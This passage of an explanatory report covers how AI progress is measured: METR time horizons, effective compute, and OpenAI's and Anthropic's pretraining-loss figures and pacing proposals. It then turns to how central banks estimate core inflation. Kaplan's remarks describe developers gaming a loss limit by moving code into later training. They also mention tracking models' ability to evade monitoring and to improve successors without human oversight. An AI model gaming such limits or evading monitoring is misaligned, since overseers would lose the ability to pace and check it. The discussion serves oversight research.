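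The logistic curve may also have the wrong shape. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take 1 to 2 hours but on none that take 2 to 4 hours. Fitting a smooth curve to this sudden drop gave an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. METR doesn't regard the 80% horizon as a fully independent measurement, because the curve has only two parameters for each model. Better results on very long tasks can therefore flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon.

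METR considers a 99% horizon impossible to estimate with its present tasks. An estimate would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and a model at that level would fail only about three of them. Even a few faulty tasks would ruin the measurement. If 2% were impossible to complete, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### Unequal doublings

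METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, which treats every doubling as an equal step. The general objections to equal units apply here too, but METR has a human time for each task, so researchers can check how closely difficulty for AI follows the logarithm of that time. Nguyen and Fithian did this using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and let the data determine its shape.

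Difficulty for AI rose with human task time in close to a straight line over most of the range, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The flexible curve predicted unseen results better than the straight line on all 12 measures. It changed the estimates most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, in some cases moving them outside METR's 95% intervals.

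Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the logarithms of the time horizons from the straight-line method. They matched those values more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on these tasks than of the human time it is supposed to show. That makes its trend more credible as a measure of progress in software but weakens the claim that "one hour" on the chart means an hour of human work.

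The line may not stay straight for tasks longer than roughly 30 hours, the longest now available. Cotra argues that long projects often consist of shorter ones, much as a school test with a hundred questions consists of a hundred very short tasks. A model that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might manage far longer projects by dividing them up, so a small gain in ability could sharply increase its time horizon. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague has proposed measuring tasks by the time a large team would need instead, because a project that many people can share is easier than an indivisible one with the same total working hours.

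METR's January note accepts a related argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. Existing data give little indication of when this would start or how fast it would happen. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing the assumption about how much harder or easier each further doubling becomes can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

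## Effective compute and pretraining loss

Effective compute measures the computation that goes into training a model, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, whereas benchmark scores and time horizons measure what the finished model can do. Analysts often infer effective compute from pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting unseen text. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures in late 2026 and proposed different ways of using such measurements to pace AI development.

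### Compute multiplied by efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Analysts usually estimate it as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable values) that the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. The coding company Magic explains in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that each parameter needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, to compute the model's output, and four more to learn from the result. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 48.9 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

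Effective compute adjusts this number for better methods:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency relative to a reference method

If a developer triples its physical compute and its methods become six times as efficient, effective compute grows 18-fold. That is 4.2 doublings, 1.6 from physical compute and 2.6 from efficiency. An analyst who counted only physical operations would miss more than 60% of those doublings.

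AI companies' early safety policies used effective compute to decide when to test models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase under its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework. If physical compute grew threefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute would grow 18-fold, and tests would be due about every 3, 6 and 7 months respectively. If efficiency didn't change, reaching Anthropic's fourfold threshold would take 15 months. A company therefore needs a reasonable estimate of its own efficiency to apply such a rule.

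### Inverting a scaling law

Developers can estimate efficiency because loss falls predictably as they add compute. For a fixed training method, the relationship, called a scaling law, is roughly

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

*L* is the loss and *C* is the physical compute. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* and *a* determine how far above *E* the loss starts and how quickly it falls. A developer trains several models of different sizes with the reference method and fits *E*, *A* and *a* to their losses.

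Solving for *C* gives the compute that the reference method would need to reach a given loss:

effective compute = (*A*/(*L* − *E*))^(1/*a*)

Suppose *E* is 0.5, *A* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.1, with *C* measured in units of 10²⁴ operations. A reference model trained with one unit has a loss of 1.0. A newer model trained with three units and a better method has a loss of 0.875. The reference method would have needed (0.5/0.375)^10, or about 18 units, to reach that loss. The newer method is therefore about six times as efficient.

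Small uncertainties in the curve become large ones when the new model is far beyond the reference models. In the table, each row assumes a different floor and adjusts the other two numbers so that the curves agree closely near the reference model:

| Assumed floor, *E* | Exponent, *a* | Effective compute at a loss of 0.875 | Effective compute at a loss of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 16.5 units | 640 units |
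| 0.5 | 0.100 | 17.8 units | 1,000 units |
| 0.6 | 0.125 | 20.0 units | 2,600 units |

The three curves produce similar estimates for the nearer model, but their estimates for the more distant one differ by a factor of four. The reference runs may not be precise enough to distinguish between the curves, and extending those runs to the new model's level would cost more than training the new model did.

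### The choice of test text and reference

Magic's figures show how much the answer can vary in practice. It compared its own training method with those of several open-weight models. To allow for differences in how models divide text into tokens, it measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the original text using the model's predictions. It then used a scaling law to calculate how many times less compute its method needed to match each model:

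| Test text | Saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Saving over Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48× | 47× |
| Computer science papers | 120× | 69× |
| Mathematics papers | 21× | 22× |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 127× | 15× |

Magic's compute saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro is six times as large on worked solutions as on mathematics papers. Magic wants its model to be good at coding and AI research, and gave subjects such as local news and sport lower priority in its training data. A single efficiency figure therefore depends on the text used to measure it as well as on the training method. It depends as much on the reference model, since on worked solutions the saving over Nemotron 3 Ultra is about an eighth of the saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro.

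The calculation also magnifies small errors in loss. On private code, increasing Magic's training compute tenfold reduced its loss only from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte. In that range, an error of 0.001 changes the estimated compute by about a third.

Efficiency can also depend on the size of the model. Suppose two methods perform equally well with a certain amount of compute, but loss falls faster with the newer one, so that their exponents are 0.08 and 0.10. If they have the same floor, the newer method's advantage with *M* times as much compute is

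advantage = *M*^(0.10/0.08 − 1) = *M*^0.25

The newer method is 3.2 times as efficient at 100 times the starting compute and 10 times as efficient at 10,000 times. If a developer adopted it and then quadrupled its compute every year, its measured efficiency would grow by 41% a year without any further inventions.

Some real improvements behave like this, but others work only on small models. Magic found this was true of many techniques from public competitions to train a tiny model quickly. Magic now tests each proposed change on three models whose training compute spans a factor of 100, and keeps the change only if the trend suggests it will help at larger scale.

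### Estimates of the growth in efficiency

Estimates of efficiency growth have risen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited a 2020 paper by his team that found growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI later used language models' losses to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or 2.8-fold growth a year. In 2025, Amodei guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold.

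*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) disputes both of the later figures. Drawing on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, it attributes most of Epoch AI's estimate to two one-off changes that matter more for larger models: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against the amount of training data. As models grew, these changes kept raising measured efficiency even though the ideas were years old. The essay, whose author had no experience of training language models, guesses that other improvements to the learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

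The essay suggests that Amodei's figure counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, but problems connecting them reduce the share of computing capacity it uses from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore that share to 60%. If an analyst counts all the new chips as growth in compute and the repair as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, the analyst counts the repair twice.

Better training data may account for more of the growth than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. The models used up to 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's compute. Patel and Han compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss, because loss partly depends on how closely the training data resembles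 the test text. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better methods by a factor of 3.7.

If the two gains multiply, the total gain is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But small models benefit more from careful data selection, because they have little capacity to spare for poor text. Patel and Han also point out that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. A comparison of small models can't measure that benefit.

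*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, estimated much faster growth, about sixfold a year. It measured performance with capability scores, which include the effects of reinforcement learning and of training data aimed at benchmark-like tasks. Neither necessarily improves a model's predictions of unrelated text, so the higher figure does not directly contradict the loss-based estimates. It covers more kinds of improvement and may also include some contamination and training to the test.

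"Catch-up" estimates, which compare a leading model with the most efficient later model that matches it, can be higher still. Magic's saving over Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, was 16-fold on mathematics papers, 31-fold on private code and 108-fold on computer science papers. Over the 14 months to September 2026, these savings equal rates of about 11-fold, 19-fold and 55-fold a year.

Such rates don't show that the whole industry is improving this quickly. Magic estimates that two other newer models, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, were only 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. A catch-up estimate compares the most efficient follower with a model that may not have been especially efficient even when it was new. Followers can also copy published techniques and train on text written by stronger models, which the first developer to reach that level couldn't do. Catch-up rates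 are useful for judging how soon a small company could match today's frontier, but a leader may be improving far more slowly.

### When outsiders don't know the compute

Most estimates for leading companies depend on guesses about their training compute. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) quotes him as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that many had used far less compute.

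When growth in effective compute is inferred from a company's models, overestimating the later model's physical compute leads to an underestimate of efficiency growth. Suppose an analyst infers that effective compute grew 30-fold, and believes that physical compute grew fivefold, from 4 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The analyst would conclude that efficiency grew sixfold. If the later model really used only 8 × 10²⁵ operations, physical compute doubled and efficiency grew 15-fold. The total is unchanged, but more of it came from better methods. If the analyst had overestimated both models' compute by the same factor, the errors would have cancelled out.

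By contrast, a forecaster who multiplies estimated compute by an efficiency figure from another source gets an effective compute figure 2.5 times too high. If the overestimates of compute grew over time, existing efficiency estimates that include Claude models are probably too low. Outsiders can't calculate how much too low, because Kaplan's statement gives only an upper limit for most of the 2026 models.

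### Loss as a measure without a pass mark

A developer can also track loss directly, without converting it to effective compute. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, a model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. The evaluator takes the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and repeats this for every token in the test text:

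loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to three tokens, the loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61)/3 = 0.80. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.2, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. A perplexity of 2.2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes from training it to compress a very large amount of text, and that later techniques mostly harness that intelligence. He sees progress in building better compressors as the key to understanding advances in AI.

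Loss registers improvements that a benchmark might miss. Suppose a test question requires an exact answer of ten tokens, and a model gives each correct token the same probability:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss on the answer | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |

The first improvement nearly halves the loss but barely changes the benchmark score. The second looks like a sudden breakthrough on the benchmark, although the loss falls by less. Loss has no pass mark, so a weak model never gets stuck at a score of zero. Measuring loss also doesn't require writing prompts for a base model (one that has finished pretraining but not later training), whose answers depend heavily on a prompt's exact wording.

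However, equal falls in loss do not necessarily mean equal gains in capability. Lewis compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not proportional to it. A model's loss also does not indicate which tasks it can do. When OpenAI published its figures, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

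### OpenAI's loss series

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its internal code. It had used the same kind of test for years because the code was not on the internet and so could not leak into ordinary training data. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an interview with the team behind that model, quotes a staff joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

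Pachocki published the results on 22 November 2026. Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the data, which covered 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the previous three years. The fit did not include OpenAI's newest internal model, which had an even lower loss.

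Don't Worry About the Vase, a blog by Zvi Mowshowitz, points out how little loss changed before GPT-5.3. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses. Apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come after pretraining. Losses began to fall clearly with GPT-5.3.

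A bend this sharp is surprising under a standard scaling law. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the gap between a model's loss and the floor, *E*, shrinks by the same percentage each year. With 18-fold annual growth and an exponent of 0.1, a gap of 0.40 falls to 0.30, 0.22 and 0.17 in successive years. The loss falls by less each year, so even keeping the annual improvement constant requires effective compute to grow faster and faster.

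We can use invented scaling laws to see what the bend might mean for effective compute. Suppose the loss was 0.90 when the pace changed, and the exponent is 0.1. With a loss floor of 0.5, a fall of 0.022 requires 1.8-fold growth in effective compute, and a fall of 0.156 requires 140-fold growth. With a floor of 0.3, the same falls require 1.5-fold and 20-fold growth. The acceleration is large with either floor, but its size is very uncertain. A proper calculation needs each model's training compute. OpenAI's chart omits this, and Raschka would like to see it on the horizontal axis.

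### Explanations for the bend

Part of the change could come from the test. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, worried that the shape of the graph was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. All the models were tested on the same sample, which makes comparisons between them less noisy, as using the same benchmark questions does. But a small sample may contain an unusual kind of code. If later training data included more code in that style, loss would fall faster on this sample than on text in general.

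A change of tokeniser, the rule that divides text into tokens, could also have distorted the earlier trend. OpenAI adopted a new tokeniser with GPT-4o. If it divides the same code into 3% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the code equally well will have a loss about 3% higher. At a loss of 0.90, the difference is 0.028, more than a year of progress at the earlier pace. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Without a correction, the measured improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be too small and the earlier trend too flat. The change could not explain the rapid fall in 2026, because it happened in 2024.

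If METR's bend reflects real progress, a burst of delayed work is a plausible cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied the accumulated research all at once and trained several larger models in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. That date is close to the bend, and gw criticises METR's report for leaving out this explanation.

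If gw is right, neither of METR's rates is a good guide to the underlying trend. The earlier rate is too slow because useful research had not yet reached a finished model, and the later one is too fast because it includes the backlog of that research. Averaging over the whole period from late 2022 to November 2026 gives a fall of about 0.05 a year, roughly twice the first rate and a third of the second. This average makes sense only if the burst is temporary, but a lasting rise in pretraining spending or faster, AI-assisted research could also have started in early 2026.

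Anthropic's data are some evidence against an explanation that applies only to OpenAI. Anthropic's published curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. But one new model can't show whether Anthropic's trend bent at the same time as OpenAI's. Losses for the next few models would be more informative. If OpenAI merely released a backlog of old research, its pace should slow once the backlog runs out.

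### Loss and capability scores

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response to Pachocki. He called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit was that it doesn't register what models learn later, through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on a Japanese news site, gives his figures for loss and for the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

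| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Similar for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3 on capability. Its loss was 0.028 lower than that of GPT-4o, also a non-reasoning model, and its capability score was 10 points higher. At the same ratio, o3's 0.002 lower loss than GPT-4o would account for less than 1 point of its 22-point lead over that model.

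In a similar example from Magic's data, the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra had a lower loss than DeepSeek V4 Pro on worked solutions to maths problems (0.619 bits per byte compared with 0.678). But after reinforcement learning, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 27% of a set of competition problems and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%. Magic suspects that Nemotron did worse because its post-training was weaker.

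Loss still matters despite these comparisons. Magic also briefly trained two of its own models, which differed tenfold in pretraining compute, with reinforcement learning. The model with the lower loss solved 72% of the competition problems and the other 31%. Magic expressed the amount of reinforcement learning as a share of each model's pretraining compute, so the stronger model may also have received more of it. Even so, a better base model seems to raise the level that similar later training can reach. Loss therefore works better as a measure of one input to capability than as a replacement for capability scores.

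The two companies' figures can't be compared directly either, because each measures loss on its own code. The oaoage summary says that only the slopes of the curves can be compared, but slopes also depend on the text used, since loss falls faster on some kinds than on others. When Magic increased its training compute tenfold, the same models' loss fell by 0.008 bits per byte on private code and by 0.060 on worked maths solutions, a slope more than seven times as steep. Comparing how much each company's slope has changed over time is safer, as long as neither company changes its test.

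### Two proposals for pacing

Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to compare their progress and to inform shared safety standards. He proposes common limits that each company could adopt individually, with each limit tied to a milestone in the company's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. He acknowledges that publishing the data would help competitors but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

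Limits on loss and on effective compute both account for improvements in efficiency, but a loss limit has the practical advantage of not requiring anyone to choose a reference method, fit a scaling law or reveal the size of a training run. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considered a loss limit a clear improvement on limiting physical compute, since efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration. Tenobrus doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure, while Cotra said it would be natural to track and limit it under many possible schemes.

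Kaplan listed two drawbacks besides the fact that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Developers can change a model's measured loss by reorganising its training or by changing the format of the test. For example, a company could leave some code out of pretraining and add it at a later stage, which would keep the base model below the limit while leaving the finished model almost as capable. Even small adjustments could matter, because a change of 0.01 in measured loss equals about five months of progress at OpenAI's pace before February 2026, or three and a half weeks at its pace since.

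He was also concerned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica describes another problem, raised in Anthropic's response, that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train models. They might then improve very quickly once the limit was lifted, much as gw thinks OpenAI did after its two stalled years.

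Anthropic instead proposes to track models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure bears most directly on Kaplan's central aim, which is to avoid AI systems improving their successors without human oversight. The company plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep supporting outside evaluators who audit developers' work. It describes its evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and acknowledges that there is no solid science of alignment yet.

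Pachocki's limits include other measurements besides loss, so his proposal and Anthropic's differ mainly in how much weight they give it. Anthropic's approach covers more of the ways a model can become dangerous, but it depends on benchmarks and judgements that are harder to standardise. A loss limit would be easier to define precisely, provided developers agreed on the text used to measure it. That text would have to stay out of everyone's training data. An outside body would probably have to hold it, because a company's code is secret from its rivals but could still end up in its own training data.

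## How inflation statisticians estimate an underlying trend

Central banks also have to separate trend from noise in inflation data. A jump in petrol prices can raise measured inflation for a month or two, and a bank that changes interest rates in response may be reacting to a rise that has already ended. Since the 1970s, statisticians have developed "core" measures of inflation, which exclude or down-weight volatile prices to show the persistent trend.

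### Headline inflation

Headline inflation is the average price change across everything households buy, weighted by spending. The United States has two main versions, the consumer price index (CPI) and the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for PCE inflation of 2% a year.

A small category can move this average a lot. Suppose petrol makes up 3% of spending and its price rises by 21% in a month, roughly the rise in March 2026. That adds 0.63 points to the month's inflation. Statisticians often annualise monthly figures by calculating what a year of such months would produce. Compounded over twelve months, petrol's contribution alone would put annualised inflation at 7.8%, almost four times the target.

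Extreme price changes occur in most months. In February 2026, according to Brookings' *What are trimmed mean and median inflation rates?*, the annualised change was −50.8% for telephone equipment and +384.6% for moving, storage and freight services. The ordinary average would be the most precise estimate of the centre of price changes if they followed a bell curve, but there are too many outliers for that. Rupert, in *Reading Inflation Through the Trimmed Mean*, estimates from 45 components of the CPI that an average without the extremes is about 2.2 times as efficient as the ordinary average, meaning it has less than half the variance, and that the median is about 6 times as efficient.

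### Excluding food and energy

The best-known core measure, core PCE inflation, leaves out food and energy every month and averages the rest. It is easy to explain, and anyone can see which prices moved it. But Verbrugge (2021), in *Is It Time to Reassess the Focal Role of Core PCE Inflation?*, argues that the list of exclusions made sense in the 1970s, when oil and food prices were unusually erratic, and is now out of date. Of the 15 categories that contributed most to monthly volatility between 1985 and 2019, core PCE excludes only petrol, natural gas and electricity. It keeps the rest, including air fares, hotels and several kinds of financial services.

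Dropping some categories also gives the others more weight. If food and energy make up 15% of spending, every remaining category counts about 18% more, including any with an extreme price change. In early 2010, core PCE inflation rebounded strongly while other trend measures kept falling. The rebound came almost entirely from financial services, whose prices statisticians partly infer from the stock market. More recently, a Federal Reserve official complained in a December speech that portfolio management fees, which rise with share prices, had added a quarter of a percentage point to core PCE inflation over the previous year (Federal Reserve, 2025).

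A fixed exclusion can also hide a persistent trend. Energy prices fluctuate from month to month, but between 1998 and 2009 they rose by about 50% relative to other prices. Core inflation excluded that rise along with the noise. Verbrugge found that core inflation ran as much as 0.49 percentage points a year below headline inflation over ten-year periods, which adds up to a gap of about 5% in the price level.

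### Medians and trimmed means

Instead of choosing categories in advance, statisticians can remove whatever happens to be extreme each month. The trimmed mean does this in four steps:

1. Sort the month's price changes from lowest to highest.
2. Add up the spending shares in that order.
3. Discard a set percentage of spending from each end.
4. Take the weighted average of what remains.

The Dallas Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, applies this to 177 categories of PCE. According to Atkinson, Dolmas and Zarutskie, in *Skewness warrants caution as Trimmed Mean PCE inflation eases*, it drops price changes below the 24th percentile and above the 69th. It therefore cuts 24% of spending from the bottom and 31% from the top, and keeps 45%. With an invented basket of eight categories, the calculation looks like this:

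| Category | Share of spending | Price change | Cumulative share | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 5% | −15% | 5% | 0% |
| Clothing | 10% | −2% | 15% | 0% |
| Groceries | 14% | 1% | 29% | 5% |
| Health care | 18% | 2% | 47% | 18% |
| Rent | 25% | 3% | 72% | 22% |
| Restaurants | 14% | 4% | 86% | 0% |
| Transport services | 10% | 6% | 96% | 0% |
| Petrol | 4% | 60% | 100% | 0% |

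The cutoffs fall partway through the weights of groceries and rent, so only part of each weight counts. The trimmed mean is (5 × 1 + 18 × 2 + 22 × 3)/45 = 2.4%. Headline inflation is 3.9%, mostly because of petrol. Leaving out groceries and petrol gives 1.6%, because the fall in electronics prices stays in and no large price rise remains to offset it.

The weighted median trims everything except the category at the 50% point of cumulative spending. In the example, that category is rent, so the median is 3%. Rent was also the median category in the actual CPI for March 2026. The Cleveland Fed's *Median CPI* page provides this measure and a trimmed-mean CPI that cuts 8% of spending from each end.

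### Why the Dallas Fed trims unevenly

Trimming equal shares from the top and bottom works well if unusually large price rises and falls balance out. In PCE data from 1977 to 2009 they usually didn't, because the biggest falls were further from the middle than the biggest rises. Statisticians call such a distribution negatively skewed. For example, if five categories have equal weights and price changes of −4%, 1%, 3%, 4% and 6%, their average is 2%. Dropping the highest and lowest raises the average to 2.7%, and a measure that did this every month would exceed headline inflation year after year. Dropping the lowest and the two highest brings the average back to 2%.

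The Dallas Fed chose the percentages that best matched three measures of the medium-term trend over those years. The correction makes the estimate worse if the skew reverses. If the five changes are −2%, 0%, 1%, 3% and 8%, the average is still 2%, but dropping the lowest and the two highest now gives 0.5%. Dropping one from each end gives 1.3%, which is also too low, but by less than half as much.

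### March and June 2026

Energy prices rose sharply in March 2026 after war in the Middle East disrupted oil supplies, then partly fell back by June. Rupert rebuilt the Cleveland Fed's trimmed mean from the CPI data to compare March with June. The median figures in the table come from the official series, which the data service FRED publishes as the *Median Consumer Price Index* (2026).

| One-month CPI inflation, annualised | March 2026 | June 2026 |
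|---|---|---|
| Headline | 12.6% | −4.0% |
| Trimmed mean (Rupert's version) | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Median (official) | 2.3% | 2.1% |

Headline inflation swung by almost 17 points between these months, the trimmed mean by about 2 and the median by 0.2. The trimmed mean was far below headline inflation in March and well above it in June. Rupert cites this in response to the criticism that trimming simply produces lower numbers. PCE inflation showed a similar pattern in March. The Dallas Fed's *Trimmed Mean PCE inflation rate* (2026) lists annualised rates of 8.3% for headline inflation, 3.6% for inflation without food and energy, and 2.9% for the trimmed mean.

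Trimming works best when the price of one product spikes and soon reverses, but the core measures can still change sharply from one month to the next. The official trimmed-mean CPI rose from 2.3% in March to 5.2% in April, according to FRED's *16% Trimmed-Mean Consumer Price Index* (2026), and the median rose to 4.9%. In June, the two measures were about 1.5 points apart. Even without the outliers, a single month is a poor guide to the trend, so analysts usually look at changes over 12 months.

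### Models of a shared trend

Trimmed means and medians look at one month at a time. Other methods use the history of each category to judge whether a change is likely to last. O'Trakoun (2023), in *An Alternative Measure of Core Inflation*, describes a model by the economists James Stock and Mark Watson that divides PCE into 17 sectors. In simplified form,

price change in a sector = loading × shared trend + sector's own trend + temporary shocks

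The loading is how strongly the sector responds to the shared trend. The model separates the parts by how long price movements last and how widely they spread. If used car prices jump for one month, the model attributes most of the jump to a temporary shock. If they keep rising while other prices don't, it raises its estimate of the sector's own trend. If inflation rises in many sectors and stays high, it raises its estimate of the shared trend. The model also estimates how noisy each sector is in each period, so an unexpected rise in a usually steady price, such as rent, changes the trend estimate more than the same rise in petrol.

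The model can therefore give an outlier partial weight instead of fully keeping or discarding it. But it needs heavy computation, and its estimates become unstable when the data are split into many more sectors. Verbrugge adds that central banks usually consider such models too complex for explaining decisions to the public. A shared trend may also have little effect in ordinary times. Rupert found that the strongest common factor in CPI components explained no more of their variation until 2019 than would be expected by chance. Even at its peak in 2023, it explained less than a quarter.

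O'Trakoun's own measure selects categories by persistence in a different sense. For each of 180 categories, it estimates how much of last month's inflation carries over into this month:

*π*ₜ = *α*(1 − *ρ*) + *ρπ*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ

Here *π*ₜ is the category's inflation this month, *α* is its average inflation, *ρ* is the share that carries over and *ε* is the new part. The measure drops categories whose *ρ* is above 0.23, on the argument that they mostly repeat past inflation and hide current inflation. It keeps large price changes unless they push *ρ* over that limit, because a period of high inflation may begin in only a few categories. The measure is noisier as a result, and since 1988 it has been more volatile than the trimmed mean or the median.

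### Judging a core measure

Nobody observes the true trend, so researchers construct a stand-in afterwards. A common choice is a centred 36-month average of headline inflation, which covers the 18 months before and after each date. They then calculate the root-mean-square error, or typical distance, between a core measure and this average:

RMSE = √(average of (core measure − smoothed trend)²)

In *Extending the Range of Robust PCE Inflation Measures*, Ocampo, Schoenle and Smith (2025) did this for 12-month inflation rates. They also tested whether each measure predicted later inflation, using the average rate between one and two years ahead. The errors are in percentage points:

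| Target and period | Excluding food and energy | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend, 1970–2024 | 1.47 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Current trend, 2000–2024 | 1.34 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Later inflation, 1970–2024 | 2.45 | 2.14 | 2.17 |

The trimmed mean and the median beat core PCE, the fixed exclusion, in every period tested, but all three were much worse at predicting inflation than at describing it. Verbrugge had found that the three tracked inflation almost equally well, with errors against a five-year average of 0.39 points for core PCE, 0.40 for the trimmed mean and 0.42 for the median. His data for this test ran from 1987 to 2017 and missed the 1970s and the surge of 2021, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

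Verbrugge preferred the trimmed mean and the median for other reasons. They were less volatile, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points compared with 0.97 for core PCE. When core and the trimmed mean diverged, core later moved to close the gap. The trimmed mean's ten-year average ranged from 0.15 points below headline inflation to 0.36 above it. Core's range was wider, from 0.49 below to 0.23 above. The median did no better than core on long-run bias, even after Verbrugge subtracted half a point to allow for the usual skew.

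A measure must also work in real time, before statisticians revise the data. Brookings reports that first estimates of the trimmed mean averaged 1.78% between 2005 and 2018, compared with 1.77% for headline inflation and 1.61% for core PCE. The trimmed mean's closeness to headline inflation is good evidence of low bias in a calm period, but a 14-year average doesn't show how quickly a measure responds when the trend changes.

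None of these tests identifies one best way to trim. Ocampo and colleagues tried every combination of whole-percentage cuts up to 50% at each end. Cutting 17% from the bottom and 19% from the top best tracked the current trend from 1970 to 2024, while cutting 35% and 41% best predicted later inflation. But the best cuts reduced the error by at most 4% compared with the better of the official trimmed mean and median, a difference that could be due to chance.

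Trims with almost equal average errors can produce different estimates in a particular month. Among those that tracked the current trend about as well as the best, the highest and lowest estimates were 0.55 percentage points apart on average, which is enough to change a decision when the target is 2%. Ocampo and colleagues suggest publishing the whole range, which tracked the trend with 15% less error than the best single trim.

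### The surge of 2021

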